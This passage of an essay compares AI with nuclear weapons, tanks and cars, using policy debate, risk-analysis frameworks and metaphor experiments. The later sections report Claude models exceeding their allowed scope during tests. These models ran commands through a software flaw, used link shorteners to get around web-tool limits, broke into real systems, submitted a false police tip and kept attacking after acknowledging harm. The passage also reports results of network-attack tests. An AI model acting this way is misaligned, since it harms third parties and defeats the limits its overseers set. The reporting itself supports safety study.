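Patel objects that a nuclear bomb does only one thing, while AI has thousands of uses and is more like industrialisation. He argues that Thompson's logic would have allowed governments during the industrial revolution to seize any factory and destroy any business that resisted. Free societies instead restricted particular weapons that industry made possible, and he wants them to ban particular destructive uses of AI.

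In February 1942 the US government stopped the production of civilian cars, and car companies switched their factories to making tanks, aircraft and other weapons. But in 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. The industrial comparison therefore supports Patel's claim that a government should not have unlimited power over an important industry, but not the idea that free societies never commandeer factories.

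His proposal also relies on an analogy, because it assumes that governments can ban the dangerous uses of AI while leaving the capability alone, as they supposedly did with industry. But where the worst possible harm was very large, governments went beyond banning the use. A 1925 treaty banned the use of chemical weapons in war, but countries went on making and storing them. The 1993 convention banned possession too, and provided for inspections of chemical plants. With nuclear weapons, which Patel includes among the products of industry, governments control the uranium and plutonium as well as the finished bomb.

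A ban on use works best when the authorities can identify an offender and the damage is limited. In Patel's example of launching cyberattacks, the damage is often limited, but the attacker may be hard to identify. A ban would be little help against someone who used AI to start a pandemic, because punishment would come too late.

Mass surveillance is difficult for another reason, which is that the government would have to enforce the ban against itself. Patel estimates what it would cost to have AI watch all of America's 100 million security cameras. One frame every ten seconds comes to about 3.15 million frames per camera a year. If each frame takes 1,000 tokens (the units in which AI companies charge) and a million tokens cost 10 cents, then:

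3.15 million × 1,000 × $0.10 / 1 million ≈ $315 per camera per year

That comes to about $30 billion a year for all the cameras. Patel expects the price of a given level of AI ability to fall tenfold each year, which would bring the cost to $300 million in two years. Until now, expense has done more than the law to prevent this kind of surveillance. Patel wants new laws against it, but he also worries that officials would abuse any broad power to regulate AI, and admits he doesn't know how to design rules that prevent such abuse.

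Patel's other objection is that the government can buy AI from several companies. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had "many other vendors", and OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Trump's order. This is strong evidence against the claim that the government had to coerce Anthropic to get a vital technology.

The reply would be weaker if the other companies adopted the same limits. Suppose six competitors each have an even chance of doing so. If they decide independently, all six will adopt them only one time in 64. But they may not decide independently. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and similar pressure from staff could lead several companies to the same decision.

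Patel concedes that it would be unacceptable for a private company to be the only one able to build overwhelmingly powerful AI. He and Thompson therefore disagree mainly about whether one company will pull far ahead. Patel expects many companies to compete, with rivals matching today's best models within about a year. That competition would stop any one company from dictating terms to the government, but he admits it would also make Anthropic's refusal to help with surveillance ineffective, because another supplier would eventually agree.

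### Does a weapons maker choose the targets?

Thompson separates his prediction from an argument about who ought to be in charge. This arms-supplier argument, a more general form of the tank argument, is that whoever sells weapons or AI to the military should not choose the targets. The reason is that voters can remove a president who misuses force, but not the head of a company.

Palmer Luckey adds that terms such as "autonomous" and "defensive" are unclear. He asks whether defending a ship during an attack counts as defence. Whoever interprets such terms in a contract has some control over operations. Luckey has an interest here too, because his company, Anduril, sells autonomous weapons and would benefit if rivals that set conditions lost contracts.

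Some evidence from the dispute supports this worry. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Amodei, testified that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. If commanders had to call Anthropic during an attack, a company would be taking part in a military decision. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations.

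Amodei accepts that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. He defends the limit on autonomous weapons mainly by saying that Claude isn't reliable enough. A manufacturer that says its missile will fail in extreme cold is not choosing a target, although it would normally let the commander decide whether to fire. The limit on surveillance is harder to defend this way, because it rests mostly on a moral judgement about what the government should do to its own citizens. But the argument that the government is accountable to voters is also weaker here, since voters cannot judge a programme they don't know about. Patel recalls that the National Security Agency secretly collected Americans' phone records for years, under a very broad reading of the law.

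The dispute also depended on whether Anthropic could switch Claude off during a war. Patel compares the danger to the one posed by Starlink, a satellite internet service that SpaceX runs and can cut off for a user, and says the military can't give a supplier a "kill switch" on something it relies on. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic can't change or shut down a model once the military has installed it. In this respect an installed copy of Claude is more like a tank than like Starlink. Anthropic could still train the next version to behave differently, although the Pentagon tests each version before using it.

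The arms-supplier argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, and Amodei, Patel and Lin all accept that the Pentagon may do so. But the argument does not justify punishing a company for declining to sell. If a tank maker turned down an order, the army would find another tank maker, and would have no reason to stop everyone else from buying the first company's trucks.

### What each speaker takes from the bomb

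Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which would profit from selling more chips to China, and he rejects the nuclear comparison altogether. He points out that huge numbers of people use Nvidia's chips for purposes such as video games and medical imaging, and that he would recommend the chips to his family, whereas nobody would recommend an atomic bomb.

Huang is right that the chips have many uses, but this does not answer Amodei, who was worried about what a rival government would do with them. Chips can be harmless in games consoles and still matter strategically when a government buys 100,000 of them for one project. Countries that export nuclear fuel for power stations also ask who is buying it.

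| Speaker | Nuclear features he applies to AI | Nuclear features he leaves out or denies | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Spread to rivals, strategic power | State control, single purpose | Keep advanced chips from China |
| Thompson | Strategic power, state control | Spread to rivals, single purpose | The state will not tolerate a defiant AI company |
| Patel | Strategic power | Single purpose; state control, unless one company is far ahead | Ban particular uses |
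| Huang | None | Single purpose, spread to rivals, strategic power | Let Nvidia sell its chips |

Amodei can consistently ask the government to control Nvidia's exports while resisting government control of Claude, because the case against arming a hostile country doesn't depend on who owns the weapons at home. But his argument about China assumes that AI will be very powerful, so he can't answer Thompson by denying it. He has to argue that even a technology this powerful should not be entirely at the government's command.

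Thompson has a similar difficulty. He favours open models and looser limits on chip sales because he thinks the best defence against AI will be more AI, although few people would want nuclear weapons to spread so freely. If he is right, AI differs from nuclear weapons in a way that weakens his prediction, because a company is much less of a threat to the state when its rivals can defend themselves with their own AI.

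## How do risk frameworks compare a self-driving car, a tank, a nuclear weapon and an AI model?

Amodei, Thompson, Patel and Huang each chose which features of a nuclear weapon to apply to AI, but none of them tried to say how large the danger is. Five of the tools risk analysts use for that are useful here: expected harm, curves that show how often disasters of each size occur, measures of whether people chose a risk and how much they dread it, a theory of how failures spread, and a grid that sorts disasters by how far they reach and how severe they are.

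### Expected harm

Expected harm is the average loss per year. An analyst multiplies the yearly chance of each possible outcome by the loss it would cause, then adds the results. Baybutt writes in *Understanding Risk Tolerance Criteria* (2012) that industrial plant safety engineers usually define risk this way, as frequency times severity.

Cars have the best data. The World Health Organization estimates that 1.19 million people died on the world's roads in 2021, and about 39,000 died on American roads in 2024. Almost all of these deaths involved human drivers. Self-driving cars cause few deaths in total mainly because there are few of them, and their death rate per mile is still uncertain.

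Nine countries hold about 12,000 nuclear warheads between them, and keep roughly 2,000 of those ready to launch at short notice. No country has used one in war since 1945, so the yearly chance of nuclear war has to be estimated, and the published estimates vary widely:

- In 2008 Martin Hellman, a cryptographer at Stanford, put the chance of a world war growing out of a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962 at between 0.02 and 0.5 percent a year.
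- In 2013 Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler modelled how often the United States or Russia might launch after mistaking a false alarm for an attack. Their 90 percent range ran from about 0.02 to 7 percent a year.
- In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute published forecasts of whether nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median expert said 5 percent and the median superforecaster (someone with a record of accurate predictions) said 1 percent. Spread evenly over the period, that is about 0.24 and 0.05 percent a year.

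The estimates differ partly because they cover different events, but much of the spread is real disagreement. There is as much disagreement about how many people would die. A 2022 study led by Lili Xia calculated that a nuclear winter after a war between the United States and Russia could starve more than 5 billion people. Other modellers think much less soot would reach the upper atmosphere.

A low estimate is therefore 5,000 deaths a year (0.05 percent of 10 million), and a high one is 25 million (0.5 percent of 5 billion). Road deaths worldwide fall between the two, so we cannot use expected harm to determine whether nuclear weapons or cars are worse.

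For tanks the calculation has an extra step:

expected harm = chance of a war × deaths that tanks would cause in it

The chance of a war can't be worked out from the tank itself. According to Uppsala University's conflict data, fewer than 20,000 people died in battle worldwide in 2005 and more than 200,000 did in 2022. Tanks did not become ten times as dangerous over that period, and nobody records which of those deaths tanks caused.

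### What a clean record can show

Two technologies can have the same expected harm and very different histories. Suppose that one of them kills 40,000 people every year, roughly as American roads do. The other has a 1 percent chance each year of killing 4 million people, and otherwise kills nobody. On average they are equally deadly:

1 × 40,000 = 0.01 × 4,000,000 = 40,000 deaths a year

But the chance that the technology with the rare disaster kills nobody for ten years is:

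0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

Over a decade, the steady risk would kill 400,000 people, while the rare disaster would have a nine in ten chance of killing no one. Someone who ranked the two by their death tolls so far would then consider the steady risk scandalous and the rare disaster harmless. There is even a 50% chance that the rare disaster won't happen for 69 years, which is longer than most safety regulators' careers.

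A clean record is still evidence, and Bayes' rule gives its weight. Suppose that we think it equally likely that a technology's yearly chance of disaster is 1 percent or 0.01 percent. Ten clean years have a probability of 0.904 if the technology is the dangerous kind and 0.999 if it is the safer kind. Our probability that it is dangerous should therefore become:

0.904 / (0.904 + 0.999) ≈ 0.475

The probability has fallen only from 50 to 47.5 percent. The 81 years since Nagasaki would lower it further, from 50 to 31 percent, if the chance of nuclear war had stayed constant. That chance probably changed, because arsenals, leaders and warning systems all did, and AI models change even faster.

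The same arithmetic applies to people who warn of disaster. Anyone can claim that a technology has a 1 percent yearly chance of catastrophe, and a decade without one will not refute them. In 2005 a survey for the US senator Richard Lugar asked security experts about the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years, and their answers averaged 29 percent. No attack occurred, which hardly counts against them, since they thought this the more likely outcome, but doesn't support them either. Someone who predicts a rare disaster needs other evidence, such as a known mechanism or a series of near misses. Barrett and his co-authors used near misses. No nuclear war has begun by mistake, so they counted false alarms and estimated how often leaders might take one for a real attack.

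Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, relies on a longer record, listing upheavals from the invention of writing to the Black Death, nuclear weapons and the internet. He observes that societies eventually learned to govern or absorb all of them. But the list could not include an upheaval that killed everyone, because nobody would have been left to record it. Makrehchi expects AI's typical effects to be predictable, but he still expects its worst possible effects to be extreme, and he compares AI with nuclear technology only in terms of those worst effects.

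### How often disasters of each size occur

Expected harm is a single number, so a steady toll of deaths and a rare catastrophe can have the same expected harm. An FN curve distinguishes them by plotting, for each number N, the yearly frequency F(N) of events that kill N or more people.

If the steady killer in the example causes 40,000 separate crashes with one death each, then F(1) is 40,000 and F(2) is zero. For the rare disaster, F(N) is 0.01 for every N up to 4 million. An event that kills k people counts once towards each of F(1), F(2) and so on up to F(k), so adding up the whole curve counts each death once:

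expected harm = F(1) + F(2) + F(3) + …

Both curves add up to 40,000, but one is tall and narrow and the other is low and extremely long.

The slope shows whether small or large events cause most of the deaths. If F(N) is proportional to 1/N^α, events in each tenfold band of sizes cause 10^(1−α) times as many deaths in total as events in the band below. Small events therefore cause most of the deaths when α is greater than 1, and the largest events do when α is less than 1.

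For road crashes, the curve of frequency against death toll is very steep. The United States has about 37,000 fatal crashes a year, and only around one of them kills ten or more people. The curve for a self-driving fleet should start out similarly steep, but nobody knows how many people the worst accident could kill, because the same software fault could affect many cars at once.

The curve for wars, which is the only one that applies to a tank, is much flatter. Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist, studied 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and found that α was about 0.5 for the larger ones. A war ten times as deadly was only about 3.4 times as rare, so the wars in each tenfold band caused about three times as many deaths in total as those in the band below. An average over past wars therefore depends mostly on the few largest, and one more world war would change it greatly.

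The nuclear weapons curve has two observed points, Hiroshima and Nagasaki, where about 110,000 to 210,000 people in total had died by the end of 1945. The rest of the curve comes from calculation, which can mislead readers because a calculated curve looks the same as one based on counted events. In 1975, a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission plotted a curve for accidents at 100 reactors next to curves for fires, dam failures and meteorites, and the reactors looked about as dangerous as the meteorites. Reviewers found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The commission withdrew its support for the study's summary in January 1979, two months before the accident at Three Mile Island.

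Some regulators give large disasters more weight than their expected harm alone would. A Dutch guideline for hazardous industrial sites requires accidents that kill ten times as many people to be a hundred times as rare. By that standard, the technology that might kill 4 million people at once is far worse than the one that kills 40,000 a year. This is reasonable because a large enough disaster also destroys the hospitals, farms and governments that survivors need.

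### Whether people chose the risk and how much they dread it

In 1969 Chauncey Starr, an engineer at the University of California, Los Angeles, asked how much risk society accepts in return for a benefit. He estimated deaths per hour of exposure for activities such as skiing, flying and using electricity, and compared them with each activity's monetary value. He concluded that people accept about a thousand times as much risk from activities they choose as from those imposed on them.

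Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, contrast surveys with Starr's method, the analysis of recorded statistics, as ways of finding out what risks people will accept. Statistics show what people do rather than what they say, but behaviour reveals a preference only if people know about a risk and could avoid it.

Passengers in a Waymo choose to ride in it, but it also puts pedestrians at risk without their consent. Some tank crews are volunteers and some are conscripts, and civilians in a tank's path have no choice. Almost nobody has a choice about the risk from nuclear weapons. If there were a 0.1 percent chance each year of a war that would kill half of humanity, each person's yearly risk would be 1 in 2,000, more than four times an average American's risk of dying on the road. Starr's method, read literally, implies that the public has accepted this risk because it lives with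 it, though it is more plausible that nobody asked the public.

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein's *Facts vs. Fears* (1980) describes surveys in which members of the League of Women Voters, students and risk experts ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. The League's members and the students put nuclear power first, while the experts put it twentieth. Both lay groups expected few deaths from it in an ordinary year, but many of them expected an enormous number in a disastrous one. Their answers reflected the rare, very deadly accidents in the tail of the FN curve, whereas the experts' answers mostly followed average deaths.

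Later surveys covered 81 hazards and found that people's ratings varied mainly along two dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity. Dread was high for risks that seemed catastrophic, uncontrollable and involuntary. Unfamiliarity was high for risks that seemed new, invisible or poorly understood by science. Car accidents scored as familiar and only moderately dreadful, while nuclear war scored near the extreme of dread but was not especially unfamiliar. The surveys did not include tanks or AI models.

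AI does not have a single place on these scales. People choose to use a chatbot, but someone whose medical records are exposed by an AI agent may never have agreed to that risk. AI also rates differently on the two parts of unfamiliarity, because millions of people know it from daily use while its developers cannot fully explain how it works. Surveys can show which features of a risk people care about, but their dread of a disaster does not measure how likely it is.

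### How failures spread

After studying the accident at Three Mile Island, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents* that two features make some systems prone to disaster. The first is complexity, which means that parts affect each other in ways operators do not expect and cannot see. The second is tight coupling, which means that one step follows another so quickly and rigidly that nobody has time to intervene. Perrow expected systems with both features to have serious accidents sooner or later, however careful their operators are, and he called these accidents normal. He also thought extra safety devices could make things worse by adding new interactions.

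Nuclear command systems have both features. On 9 November 1979, screens at American air-defence headquarters showed a massive Soviet missile attack because a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Officers checked the satellites and radars, found no missiles, and ended the alert within minutes. They could not have taken much longer, because a missile takes about half an hour to fly between the two countries.

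One car in traffic is loosely coupled to the others, because other drivers can brake or steer around it. A fleet that relies on the same software and control centre is more tightly coupled, as Baidu's passengers experienced in Wuhan. A tank is complicated, but its crew can stop, get out and look when something goes wrong. Under Perrow's theory, the tank is therefore closest to a single car, despite their different purposes.

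Perrow's theory is hard to use as a measuring tool because complexity and coupling have no agreed units, and people tend to find plenty of both in a system that has just failed. The long peace between nuclear powers might mean that Perrow was too pessimistic, or that the accident he expected has not happened yet.

### How far a disaster reaches

The philosopher Nick Bostrom classifies risks by scope and severity. In his 2013 version, scope ranges from one person to a local area, the whole world and all future generations, while severity ranges from imperceptible to endurable to crushing. He gives a fatal car crash as an example of a crushing risk to one person. An existential risk is crushing for all future generations, and human extinction is the clearest example.

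A tank's harm is local but can be crushing, as when an army destroys a town. A nuclear war could do crushing harm worldwide without causing human extinction. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, the median nuclear expert gave a 0.55 percent chance that nuclear weapons would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.07 percent.

Bostrom treats probability as a separate dimension, so the grid shows what a technology could do, not how likely it is to do it. The grid is easy to misuse because almost any powerful technology can be placed in the worst corner by imagining a long enough chain of events. An entry there should therefore come with a mechanism and a probability estimate.

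### Where the rankings disagree

| | Self-driving car | Tank | Nuclear weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | Low per mile for injuries, unsettled for deaths | Depends on whether there is a war | About 5,000 to 25 million deaths a year, by judgement |
| Frequency of large disasters | Steep curve, with an unknown end for fleet faults | Same curve as for wars | Two bombings, then calculation |
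| Who chose the risk | Passengers, but not pedestrians | Some soldiers, but not civilians | Almost nobody |
| Dread | Moderate for car accidents | Not rated | Extreme |
| Complexity and coupling | Loose for one car, tighter for a fleet | Fairly loose | Complex and tight |
| Scope and severity | A few people, crushing | A region, crushing | The world, crushing |

Cars of all kinds, not only driverless ones, have caused the most deaths in the past ten years, followed by tanks, while nuclear weapons have caused none. Bostrom's grid ranks the three in the opposite order. Neither ranking is wrong, but a government should use the death count to decide how many ambulances to buy, not to decide whether to keep missiles on high alert.

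The tank is the least useful of the three comparisons for measuring danger. If a country keeps 1,000 tanks for 50 years and is at war in only one of those years, the tanks may kill thousands of people that year and harm almost nobody in the other 49, outside training accidents. Deaths per tank per year would mostly measure how often the country goes to war. We also don't know what would have happened without the tanks. The army might have killed as many people with artillery, or a neighbour might have invaded sooner because there were no tanks to stop it.

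Nuclear weapons partly share this problem, since they too may prevent wars. But a nuclear war cannot happen without them, so we can attribute the probability of at least that kind of disaster to the weapons. Saying that AI is "about as dangerous as a tank" gives no estimate of harm until someone specifies who is fighting whom. The tank comparison is more useful in arguments about command, which do not require such an estimate.

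### Filling in the column for AI

| Tool | What can be entered for an AI model | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | No single figure | Undefined until someone names the model, the user and the access |
| Frequency of large disasters | Counts of small incidents, and forecasts of very large ones | Data at one end, judgement at the other |
| Who chose the risk | Users, but usually not third parties | Undefined until someone names the use |
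| Dread and unfamiliarity | Survey ratings | Data, about people rather than harm |
| Complexity and coupling | Complex, with coupling that the operator chooses | Undefined until someone connects the model to something |
| Scope and severity | From a nuisance to extinction | Data for nuisances, judgement for extinction |

The data on small incidents improved in 2026. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world effect. *Anthropic Says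 Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

We can calculate rates from other reports, and they differ enormously. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found three of them in about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought the model might have had internet access, a rate of one in 47,000. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found the same three, a fourth that Anthropic had already identified, and nothing else as severe, which gives a rate of one in 120 million.

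The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, got a very different result when it tested Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs (21 percent), and these affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the true rate in that set-up could plausibly be from about 11 to 35 percent.

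These rates do not contradict each other. AISI had given the model a hacking exercise, switched off its cyber safeguards and deliberately connected it to the internet. Most of the 481 million transcripts came from work in which a break-in was impossible or irrelevant. Adding more such transcripts would have improved the rate without making any model safer.

In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported how OpenAI's models performed when told to attack Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. If the runs were independent,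 we can be 95 percent confident that GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on that network is at least 78 percent, because 0.78¹² is about 0.05.

This is good data about capability, but it is not an estimate of harm. AISI had turned off the safeguards that public users face. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. To get from the test to expected harm, an analyst would need a longer calculation:

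expected harm = attempts × chance the model cooperates × chance the attack succeeds × loss

AISI measured the chance of success against one network without defenders, and OpenAI has published something close to the chance of cooperation. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the models into forbidden cyber work, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent, which means they cooperated with 8.5 and 41 percent. Roughly combining these figures with AISI's results suggests that Astra is more dangerous for attacking a network like Zero Energy, even though it refuses more often. An attacker who asked once for help would succeed about 8.5 percent of the time with Astra and never with Sol.

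Risk also depends on the user, and OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from people the company has flagged as high-risk. But an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of getting past the refusals, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed would be about 59 percent. If a model's weights were open and someone had trained away its refusals, the chance that it would cooperate would be close to 100 percent.

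Nobody knows how many attempts to expect or how much the victim would lose in each. Even with perfect information, "GPT-6 Astra" would have no single expected harm, because the figure depends on whether the user is a hospital's accountant or a criminal gang. The entry is therefore undefined, whereas the yearly chance of nuclear war is a definite quantity that nobody knows.

The question about AI becomes definite if it covers all models and all users together. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. Both figures were several times higher than the same groups' estimates for nuclear weapons. These AI estimates are judgements that can't be checked against a series of past cases, and the forecasters made them before any of the models described here existed.

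Perrow's theory fits the incidents better than the numerical tools do. In the four cases that Anthropic described in September, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Claude therefore mistook real computers for part of the exercise. The 1979 incident involved the opposite mistake, when an exercise was taken for a real attack. In every case, the trouble came from an unexpected connection between a test and the outside world, which no one would have found by inspecting either of them alone.

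### Harm that nobody ordered

In July 2026 Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, where the model submitted a form suggesting it might have information about a case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam in the site's records, and that the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them in October.

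Dangers from accident, use and possession are easy to tell apart for the older machines, but this case does not fit neatly into any of the three. Nobody used the model to deceive the police. Restricting who may possess it would not have helped, because its developer was running it. It was an accident in the sense that nobody meant any harm, but nothing broke. The model was carrying out tasks on web pages, as intended, and the harm came from the task it chose.

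The difference is clearer in what Anthropic calls persistence, where Claude sometimes works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot finish a task as given. Engineers who guard against accidents usually assume that faults do not look for gaps. If two independent safeguards each stop 99 percent of faults, only one fault in 10,000 gets past both. But if an agent can try 100 different routes to its goal, each with an independent 1 percent chance of being open, the chance that at least one is open is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Guarding against such an agent is more like guarding against the enemy who tests a weapon's weaknesses, although no enemy is involved.

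One could reasonably argue that this is still an accident caused by poor training, and that Anthropic is right to respond by changing the training. The evidence so far supports a modest version of the problem. Anthropic found that in the four break-ins the models kept to their assigned exercises, did not coordinate with other agents and did not conceal evidence, and that some tried to stop. But it also found that when researchers altered a transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged the greater chance of harm and attacked anyway.

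Even if a model has no aims of its own beyond its task, a safety case for an AI agent has to include the actions the agent might choose, as well as the faults it might develop and the people who might misuse it. Car crash records and warhead counts don't cover actions that the system itself might choose.

### Which comparisons mislead

In 1988 Vincent Covello, Peter Sandman and Paul Slovic wrote a manual for the managers of American chemical plants, who had to explain the risks of their emissions to the neighbours. Its chapter *Purposes for Providing Risk Comparisons* ranks comparisons by how likely people are to find them relevant and honest:

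1. The same risk at two times, the risk against an official standard, or different estimates of the same risk.
2. The risk of acting against the risk of not acting, alternative solutions to the same problem, or the same risk in other places.
3. An average risk against its peak, or one source of a disease against all its sources.
4. Risk against cost or benefit, other risks from the same source, or other specific causes of the same illness.
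5. Unrelated risks.

The manual's classic example of a bad comparison is telling people at a public meeting that the plant's emissions are less dangerous than their drive there. The speaker seems to argue that a smaller risk must be more acceptable, and that people who drive have given up the right to object to the plant. Neither conclusion follows, because the drivers chose to drive, are used to it and have some control over it, whereas someone else decided to expose them to the emissions. The manual says people care most about whether a risk is catastrophic, dreaded, voluntary, new, familiar or controllable, and comparisons that ignore these factors are the most likely to anger them.

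On this scale, comparing a Waymo with a human driver belongs in the second rank, because both are ways of making the same journey. So does comparing an AI model that reads X-rays with a radiologist. Claims that AI in general is safer than driving, or as dangerous as a nuclear weapon, belong in the fifth. The manual applies to alarming comparisons as well as reassuring ones, since it advises companies to find comparisons that make clear when a risk is serious. It also tells speakers to admit their own interest in the answer, which would apply to an AI company that compared its own product to a car or a competitor's to a nuclear weapon.

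The manual's ranking came from its authors' experience. For *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?*, Roth, Morgan and colleagues (1990) asked four groups of people to judge 14 of the manual's example statements, and found no correlation between their answers and the ranking. Slovic, Kraus and Covello (1990), two of whom had co-written the manual, accepted the main lesson in *What Should We Know about Making Risk Comparisons?* They wrote that people who draft such messages cannot accurately predict how others will interpret them, and should test them first.

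The argument that compares AI with driving has a logical flaw, which remains even if an audience likes the comparison, so the test does not fix it. Sandman (1993), in *Is This a Good Risk Comparison?*, suggests questions that check the argument as well as its reception. He asks whether the speaker is sure of the data about both risks, and whether the comparison tries to decide in advance what people should accept. "AI is safer than driving" fails on the data alone, because there is no number for the risk from AI.

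A top-ranked comparison can still mislead. OpenAI's refusal rates compare the same risk at two times, but anyone who heard only those figures would think the danger had fallen.

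## Do comparisons change how people judge a technology?

Roth and colleagues asked people what they thought of various risk comparisons, which doesn't show whether a comparison changes anyone's opinion of the risk itself. To test that, researchers give people the same facts with different comparisons and then ask them to judge the risk.

The psychologist Thomas Gilovich reported early experiments of this kind in *Seeing the past in the present* (1981). In one, 42 political science students read about an invented international crisis and recommended what to do. Some details in one version recalled the Second World War, which followed Britain and France's concessions to Hitler at Munich, while details in another recalled Vietnam. For example, refugees fled in boxcars in the first version and in small boats in the second. These details have no bearing on whether sending troops would work, but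 students who read the first version were more inclined to intervene.

The students were influenced by similarities that had no connection to the conclusion, which are the kind Bartha's test would rule out. But an experiment on 42 people is too small to measure how strong that influence was.

### One role brings others with it

In January 1991, on the first two days of the Gulf War, Spellman and Holyoak (1992), in *If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?*, asked students in Los Angeles to suppose that Saddam Hussein was Hitler and to match the other leaders and countries to those of World War II. Of the 122 who tried, only 42 gave answers complete and clear enough for the main analysis. Of those 42, 34 matched leaders and countries consistently. For example, students who matched President Bush with Churchill also matched the United States with Britain, while those who matched him with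 Roosevelt matched it with the United States of World War II.

Students' match for the United States also affected how they matched other countries. Of the 16 who matched the United States with itself and found a match for Saudi Arabia, eight matched Saudi Arabia with Britain. None of the seven who had already matched the United States with Britain did.

In a second experiment, 76 students first read one of four short histories of the Second World War. Two of the histories encouraged them to separate a leader from his country, for example by stressing Churchill's personal role and America's role as a nation. This made little difference, and 88 percent of the 50 clear answers still kept leader and country together.

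Gentner's structure-mapping theory would predict this. It also fits Thompson's use of Amodei's remark about chips. The remark implied roles for Anthropic and the government that Amodei had not meant to assign.

Spellman and Holyoak write that it would be no great exaggeration to say that the United States went to war over an analogy. Their experiments can't support that claim, because they told students to accept the analogy and did not measure the students' support for the war. Surveys come closer to supporting it. Americans who preferred the Second World War analogy to the Vietnam one tended to favour military action, a link that Schuman and Rieger's *Historical analogies, generational effects, and attitudes toward war* (1992) examined. But people who already wanted a war may have chosen the analogy that supported their view.

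### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known experiments avoid that problem by randomly assigning the comparison each person reads. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a paragraph about rising crime in an imaginary city called Addison. Half read a version that described crime as a wild beast preying on the city, and the rest read one that described it as a virus infecting the city, with the same crime figures. The students then wrote what Addison should do.

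People generally want to hunt a real beast, and to find the source of a real virus and stop it spreading. The students proposed similar responses to crime. Of those who read about crime described as a beast, 74 percent mainly proposed enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, compared with 56 percent of those who read about it described as a virus. The rest mainly proposed social reforms, such as better schools. Only 3 percent said the metaphor had influenced them most, while the majority cited the crime figures.

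Later experiments in the series narrowed down the cause:

- Changing a single word ("beast" or "virus") in the opening sentence had nearly the same effect, with 71 percent choosing enforcement after "beast" and 54 percent after "virus".
- The effect vanished when people thought of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" first and then read a report without the metaphor. Merely having the word in mind was not enough.
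- The metaphor also changed what people wanted to find out. After "beast", 40 percent chose to look into the police or prisons rather than schools or the economy, compared with 22 percent after "virus".
- When the metaphor came in the last sentence instead of the first, it had no detectable effect on that choice.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that an early metaphor shapes how people understand what they read next. If they are right, a comparison in a headline should influence readers more than the same comparison in a closing paragraph.

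### The effect shrinks

*Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013) found that the effect persisted when people chose from a list of policies instead of writing their own. *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) repeated that version and improved it by adding a group who read that crime was a "problem", and by asking for people's views beforehand in two of its four experiments. The first experiment had 253 Dutch participants, and the others had 259, 252 and 1,026 Americans.

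None of the four experiments found an effect of the metaphor. Reading about crime did move people toward enforcement, whichever word the text used. On a scale from 0 (reform) to 2 (enforcement), the Dutch average rose from 1.16 to 1.44 after reading, and the first American group's rose from 0.75 to 1.15.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* that the dispute depended on how one of the five policies, neighbourhood watch schemes, was classified. Steen and colleagues had followed earlier practice and counted these as enforcement, but a new survey suggested that Americans had come to see them as closer to reform. With that policy reclassified, the combined data from Steen's largest experiment and a new one showed a small effect in the expected direction, whereas under the old classification they had pointed in the opposite direction.

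A result is fragile if it changes direction when researchers reclassify one answer, even for a good reason. Thibodeau and Boroditsky therefore ran another experiment that offered only two policies, more street patrols or better education, and again found a modest effect.

| Experiment | People | Enforcement after "beast" | Enforcement after "virus" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
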